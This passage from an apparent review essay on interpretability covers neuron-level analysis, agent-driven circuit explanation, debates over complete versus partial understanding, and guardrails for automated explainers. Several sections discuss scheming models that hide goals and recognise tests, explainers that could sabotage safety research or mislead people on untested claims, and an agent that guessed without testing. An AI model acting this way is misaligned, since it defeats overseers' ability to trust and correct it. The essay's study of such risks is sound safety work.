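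Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the effect of the threshold by testing how well texts that activate one unit can be told apart from texts that activate other units. The neurons of Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as transcoder features on their strongest activations, but noticeably worse across the full range.

Ignoring weak activations is easier to justify if the model makes little use of them. Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal et al. (2026) tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those MLPs raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A small rise in loss can still hide lost abilities, as the sceptics argued in the 2023 debate. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that the model keeps about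 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%, because the test left out one MLP that is always on.

*Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical reactions to the essay. Potts considers it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. Hilton's figure does not contradict Cammarata's, because a network can have readable neurons even if people have read almost none of the network, but it limits what can be concluded from Cammarata's.

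### Other evidence on neurons

The strongest evidence against a general trend towards readable networks comes from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, which collected more than 130,000 human responses about 767 units in nine image models. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), and the latest seemed harder. This conflicts with Cammarata's view that architectural progress happened to make networks more readable. Both could be right if only some changes help, since he picked specific improvements and the study tested models as their developers had built them. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* gives another counterexample. In AlexNet, an even older image model, combinations of neurons explained more than single neurons and were easier to understand.

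The results for language models are more favourable to neurons. Transluce had already automated the description of neurons, using a pipeline of models with only 8 billion parameters. *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* (Steinhardt) reports that the descriptions are at or slightly above human quality. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Transluce and Stanford then built circuits from neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, which mixes the contributions of all the neurons. Measuring the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating effects closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. About 200 neurons were enough to explain how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject.

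They also repeated the Dallas example on the chat version of this model. Their method found 257 important neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found with transcoder features in a different model. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. The method didn't require training a dictionary, but people still chose the 23 neurons. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Naming a state capital is also a simple task, and a Transluce researcher has objected that the neuron descriptions and circuits did not explain complex behaviour.

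Shabalin and Piotrowski, who worked with Anthropic, found that transcoders often rediscover neurons. In the later layers of Gemma 3, features that closely match a single neuron account for 58% of feature activity in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. The other features vary more from one training run to the next. Transcoders are still better than neurons at capturing very specific concepts. For a given two-word phrase, the best transcoder feature was active on the phrase in 76% of cases, while the best neuron almost never was. Transcoders therefore use some of their computation to copy parts the model already had and some to capture detail that single neurons lack.

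Part of the confusion may come from judging a neuron only by the text that activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a Llama neuron that is active on questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John" as an output. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

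Readable neurons are useful in practice, though trained methods sometimes work better. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but they steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. A Claude agent or a simple search chose the neurons without labelled examples.

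### When agents do the reading

Even if almost every neuron is readable, a large model has too many for people. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%:

| Model family | Increase in parameters, smallest to largest | Increase in neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 100 times | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 23 times | 6.1 times |
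| OLMo | 7 times | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 4 times | 1.4 times |

The number of neurons needed for a single token grows more slowly than the parameter count, closer to its square root, but it does not level off. This is some of the first direct evidence for the premise that larger models contain more to explain. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for one token. At one minute per neuron, a person would need more than two working years to read them.

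Agents can already do much of this reading. Tigges and colleagues had agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given only a description, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. But this test used random text for comparison, so a description that was too broad could still pass. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, which reversed 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Agents also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

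These results weaken the bitter-lesson critique where it is usually strongest, because agents can do much of the work that researchers used to do to explain a network through its own neurons and connections. This kind of analysis then has an advantage over sparse autoencoders and transcoders, because it uses all the computation to study the network instead of using some to train an imperfect substitute. In a related point about their sparse models, Gao and colleagues suspect that automated interpretability is limited more by a lack of good basic units than by a lack of capable agents.

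Describing single neurons is the easiest part to automate, because a prediction about when a neuron will be active can be scored as right or wrong. An explanation of a whole behaviour has to combine thousands of these descriptions with an account of attention, and there is no comparable way to score it. Arora and colleagues say that a later automated pipeline, which groups neurons and describes the groups, goes a long way towards solving this. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the choice of prompts also matters, because one purpose of the field is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, and an agent that studies ordinary text may never see the relevant activations.

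Agents could also repeat, on a larger scale, the mistake made in Drori's pruning runs. If they are rewarded for finding small circuits that give the right answers, more computation will produce more circuits like the one for the nonsense task. Drori exposed the pronoun shortcut with a few prompts in which both names had the same gender, but first had to suspect that it existed.

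## Whether an explanation must end in human understanding

Agents can now describe neurons faster than anyone can read the descriptions. Defenders of human-centred interpretability can therefore accept that computation will take over the analysis and still object that it cannot take over the reading:

1. The purpose of interpretability is to let people judge whether a model is safe to use.
2. A person can take in only a short account.
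3. However much computation goes into the analysis, human comprehension therefore remains the limit.

### Testing the premises

Much of the field assumes the first premise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that let networks generalise. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) attributes a similar belief to the field and adds that its evidence still depends more on human judgement than on mathematical laws.

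The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on AI alignment, defines explanation without mentioning a reader. In ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny networks, an explanation is an estimate of how well a network performs, deduced from its weights instead of from sample runs. One of the networks has ten parameters and picks out the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. Its answer depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions the sign is always right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the network errs only when the two numbers are almost equal:

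error rate ≈ 1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000

This is very close to the measured rate, and finding it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. For larger networks, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) proposes the practical target of matching the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of computation.

*Returning to ARC* (2026), by ARC's executive director, describes the larger plan. ARC wants to find explanations by gradient descent, use them to predict how a model will behave outside its training data, and then improve the training objective. The director gives a less than 50% chance that finding such explanations is tractable, and about a 10% chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals in time. If the plan worked, people would read a prediction about the model and might never read the explanation behind it. ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic,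 but "perhaps not" interpretability. People would still decide whether to use the model, so the first premise still holds, but they could do so without understanding the mechanism.

The second premise is hard to deny if someone has to hold the whole explanation in mind at once, and Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about compression relies on it. Potts describes a stronger version held by some sceptics, in which faithful explanations grow more complex as systems do, until the explanations are useless to people.

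But people can learn new concepts, as Nanda illustrated in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Researchers found chess problems that DeepMind's AlphaZero could solve and grandmasters could not, and built a course around a concept AlphaZero seemed to use. The grandmasters, including former world champions, learned it. Nanda knows of no other case in which people have extracted superhuman knowledge from a model, and says this one took a lot of trouble. Teaching people thousands of unfamiliar concepts this way would be slow.

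The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that the length of the account is what stops people from understanding a model. ARC's experience suggests that people may first fail to find a correct analysis, a problem that a better memory would not solve. Its researchers have not been able to fully explain a network with 432 parameters, which would fit on a printed page. The network finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do, and built a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they could not match most of the trained neurons to the ones they had designed, or use their partial account to estimate the network's accuracy well.

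### Four meanings of understanding

Whether human comprehension limits interpretability also depends on what people need to be able to do. Understanding a model may mean predicting its behaviour on new inputs, intervening on it successfully, following a short causal explanation of it, or looking up any part of it on demand.

Even a correctly labeled circuit may be too large for a person to understand. In a hypothetical case, a coding assistant asks for permission before deleting some files but not others. Researchers find the circuit responsible, which has 10,000 features, each with a correct label and connections to 50 later features. At one minute per label, a person could read all the labels in about four working weeks. Reading the 500,000 connections at the same pace would take more than four years.

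A computer can predict whether the assistant will ask by running the circuit on a new request. A person using the labels can predict this only in clear cases. If 160 active features make asking more likely and 140 make it less likely, the labels give the direction of each influence, but the decision depends on the sum of all 300 strengths. Running the circuit does not make a person better at predicting the decision from the labels, and for a single request it may offer little that running the assistant would not.

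**Intervention.** Researchers can use the labels to choose what to change. They might suppress a feature for "the user is an administrator" and find that the assistant now asks every time. This requires only knowledge of one feature and a way to test the result, but it can succeed for the wrong reason. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda discusses an experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also gave train directions to Rome, as if the old fact were gone. The edit had probably left the old fact in place and overridden it with a much stronger signal. When a prompt mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered Rome. Such side effects are hard to rule out in the assistant example, because testing every pair of features would take almost 50 million experiments.

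Anyone can follow the causal story "The assistant asks for confirmation if the file looks important and nobody has approved the deletion." Suppose this story is right for 97% of deletions. If the assistant deletes 1,000 files a day, the story will be wrong about 30 times a day, and a person who knows only the story cannot tell when. Correct labels do not fix this, because the errors come from features missing from the story.

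A manager who wants to know whether the assistant treats backup files differently can search the labels and read the few that matter. Searching works less well for showing that something is absent. A commenter on Leo Gao's defence of complete understanding points out that a sure answer to one question requires an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere changes it. Backup attention heads and heads that oppose the right answer make such arguments difficult. Nanda adds that even a full list of a model's concepts may have no entry for deception, since deception could emerge from many simple rules of thumb. For example, the assistant might stop asking whenever five harmless features are active together, and none of the 10,000 labels would describe this.

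Human understanding strictly limits causal stories and predictions made without a computer. It matters much less for intervention and lookup, which require a person to consider only a few parts at a time.

### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, set out his case in December 2025 in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, partly in reply to colleagues who had turned to more practical goals. His first argument is that studying a model's mechanisms could separate hypotheses that behavioural tests cannot. A model that passes every safety test may have the goals its developers intended, or it may be scheming, which means hiding other goals until it can act on them. As long as the model recognises the tests, both hypotheses predict the same answers, but the mechanisms that produce those answers should differ.

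Gao compares this to debugging software. A programmer using print statements gets a few bits of information from each run and pieces together a picture that may be misleading. A debugger shows the program's state directly and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once.

His second argument is that understanding lasts longer than a technique that merely works. Future systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, and developers who know why an alignment method works are more likely to notice when a change is about to break it.

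Gao concedes that "full understanding" has no precise definition, but thinks researchers can measure progress towards it. They can test explanations of features by replacing a model's activations with values predicted from the explanations and checking whether the model still performs well. They can test a circuit with causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that should be interchangeable if the proposed explanation is right. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures, he says, so researchers have to start with weaker ones and raise the standard over time. He thinks a fully interpretable GPT-1 is a plausible goal, and expects that studying it would help with GPT-2.

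These measures test prediction, which a computer can do, so none of them requires a person to hold the whole model in mind. The commenter who raised the problem of hidden structure argues to Gao that if one person must be able to answer any question about the model, the goal is out of reach, because a model contains far too much detail. If strong but fallible arguments are enough, the commenter sees little reason to distinguish the ambitious programme from the practical one.

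Gao's first argument is a good reason to look inside models, but it does not show that the understanding has to be complete. A single well-chosen measurement may be enough to distinguish two hypotheses already stated. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, steering vectors helped show how the model behaved when it was less likely to suspect it was being tested. Completeness matters more when nobody has proposed the true explanation.

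Human understanding may also matter when developers train against what their tools detect. Another commenter argues that any practical signal is of limited use, because training against it rewards models for hiding what it measures. Deeper understanding might be harder to evade and would let developers correct the cause of a problem. Barez and colleagues similarly rate ambitious interpretability as highly robust to deception but hard to scale, and practical work as easier to scale but only moderately robust. These ratings are judgements, because nobody understands any large model completely and so nobody can test whether such understanding works on a deceptive one.

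### The case for partial understanding

Nanda, who once shared Gao's hopes, said in the interview that full understanding "hasn't really panned out", although using a model's internals to learn about it had gone well. One difficulty is that models do many things in parallel. When a model outputs that Michael Jordan played basketball, it may have looked up the fact, but "basketball" may also be a more likely output because the word "Jordan" appears and because basketball is a common sport. A full explanation would have to include every such influence, however small.

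Nanda therefore no longer expects researchers to understand a model so fully that the unexplained part is too small to contain deception. He does not think any other safety method can guarantee that a model is not deceptive either, and compares this to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. He still thinks it would be very useful to find deceptive AI "mediumly reliably". Wiblin summarises the aim as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other safeguards to cover the gaps.

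Those figures would mean catching a given concept at a given moment about 81% of the time. How much this helps depends on what the other safeguards miss. Three safeguards that each miss 20% of dangerous actions would together miss only 0.8% if their failures were unrelated, but 20% if they all failed on the same actions. Combining tools that read activations with tests of behaviour may help because the tools may catch what the tests miss. But a model capable enough to evade one safeguard may be better than average at evading the others.

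Partial understanding also needs a standard, since almost any account is partly right. Nanda's standard is success on a real task. If researchers with a new technique find a model's hidden goal faster than researchers without it, he does not mind that their account misses some nuance. In the contest that Marks and colleagues ran, a team using a sparse autoencoder finished first. This is the kind of evidence Nanda wants, though it is only one result from a handful of teams.

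The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), objects that such standards gradually displace understanding. Interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but their results compete with those of simpler methods that skip this work. Improved scores are easier to see than insights, so research that beats the simpler methods continues, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. yogesh wants researchers to commit either to understanding models or to improving a chosen measure.

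The essay's main example is the natural language autoencoder. yogesh argues that it fails as an explanation because nobody can trace one of its statements back to the part of the activation that led to it, and that it may also fail as a safety tool because it can describe thoughts the model never had. The first criticism is sound, and the autoencoder's developers acknowledge the problem, but the second is too strong because the autoencoder's output led researchers to faulty training examples that they could then check directly.

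yogesh offers no evidence of how much research has been lost in this way, but the mechanism is plausible. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports Google DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks and still warns of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to drift away from its purpose once people optimise it. Prediction and intervention are also much easier to score than a person's grasp of a causal story or ability to find the right part of a circuit. If practical scores do crowd something out, it is likely to be the kinds of understanding that involve a human reader.

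### Letting another AI do the understanding

If no person can take in the whole explanation, an AI system might do so and answer people's questions about it. But the AI system would be another large network, and activation explainers are known to make things up. Requiring people to understand this system first would again require them to understand a large network. They can instead test its answers by checking its predictions against the model's behaviour and by making the interventions that its explanation implies.

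This works only if somebody runs the tests. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave agents 84 of the known circuits from InterpBench. These circuits do simple jobs such as counting and have 163 parts in all. For each part, the agent had to observe the part's activity, propose a role for it and test the proposal with an intervention. The best agent at this task chose the right type of role for 79% of the parts, and the best agent at describing a circuit's overall task was right 83% of the time.

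Testing was the weak step. In a sample of 17 parts, the hypotheses of the three strongest models almost always followed from what they had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose tests were weaker. Newer models write better code, so some of these failures will probably disappear.

Another result is harder to attribute to coding. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, an agent that was free to choose its own method. It made a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other 4 it guessed from examples of inputs and outputs without loading the model. It still identified the circuit's task 76.7% of the time, exactly as often as the agent that had to test its hypotheses, so someone who saw only the final answers could not have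 told which explanations had been tested and which were guesses.

Good results on known circuits may not carry over to real ones either. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the best descriptions of the small circuits. But when it described the ten parts of a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, human raters judged seven of the descriptions wrong, because they often presented signals that accompany the answer as causes of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight of the ten right.

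Some checks can show whether an explainer uses its evidence. Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled data into the experimental results their agent received on the IOI task. An agent reciting published findings from memory should have done equally well. Its accuracy fell sharply, but only once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so memory may have helped at lower levels. They also tested whether heads that the agent had grouped together do the same job, by swapping the heads' weights and measuring how much the model's output changed. This check doesn't require a human explanation for comparison, but it tests only the grouping, not the agent's description of it.

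More computation can allow more checking. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes an explainer that splits its draft answer into separate claims and tests them on the target model before it replies. This takes about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 for the same system without the tests. The researchers measured whether the explanations helped by having a language model use them to predict the target's behaviour. They did not run the same experiment with people, so the results show that another model can use the explanations, but not whether a person can.

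A misaligned explainer is a more serious problem than a careless one. Nanda warns that such a system might sabotage safety research, and that sabotage is easier where results depend on judgement. He considers interpretability moderately dependent on judgement, since it involves experiments but also much interpretation. An explainer that could guess which claims people would test might describe those accurately and mislead people about the rest.

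### Guardrails for automated interpretability

Barez and colleagues propose five layers of protection:

| Layer | What auditors or regulators do | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Have experts check a random share of explanations, without knowing which ones the automated checks flagged | Errors that a specialist can recognise |
| Consistency and causal checks | Repeat explanations with different settings and models, and test some by intervention | Unstable or merely correlational explanations |
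| Adversarial tests | Plant features designed to produce false explanations | Explainers that a model could fool |
| Error estimates | Require confidence levels and error rates, measured partly on known mechanisms | Overconfidence |
| Rules for use | Treat untested explanations as weak evidence, and repeat the analysis after the model or the tools change | Claims that are out of date or too broad |

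Each layer has a gap that the others partly cover. Repeated explanations can agree and all be wrong. Barez and colleagues themselves warn that one explainer can make the same mistake on every feature it describes, whereas human researchers work somewhat independently. Gemini's results on the addition circuit show the weakness of error rates measured on known mechanisms. Planted features test only the tricks that auditors have thought of. Blind review is a sensible defence against automation bias, the tendency to trust a result because it looks rigorous, but experts still need enough time and evidence to disagree with a fluent explanation.

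Under this scheme, people decide what counts as a valid explanation or a worrying finding, automated systems apply those criteria at scale, and people investigate the cases the systems flag. A decision-maker then mainly needs to understand which tests the explanations passed and how often such tests fail. That account can stay short even as the model grows, so the argument from human comprehension is much weaker wherever a test can settle the question.

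Barez and colleagues point out that a model's reports about itself cannot establish that it has no hidden objective, and neither can passing a finite set of outside tests. A person who relies on an AI explainer for that assurance has to trust that the explainer looked in the right places.
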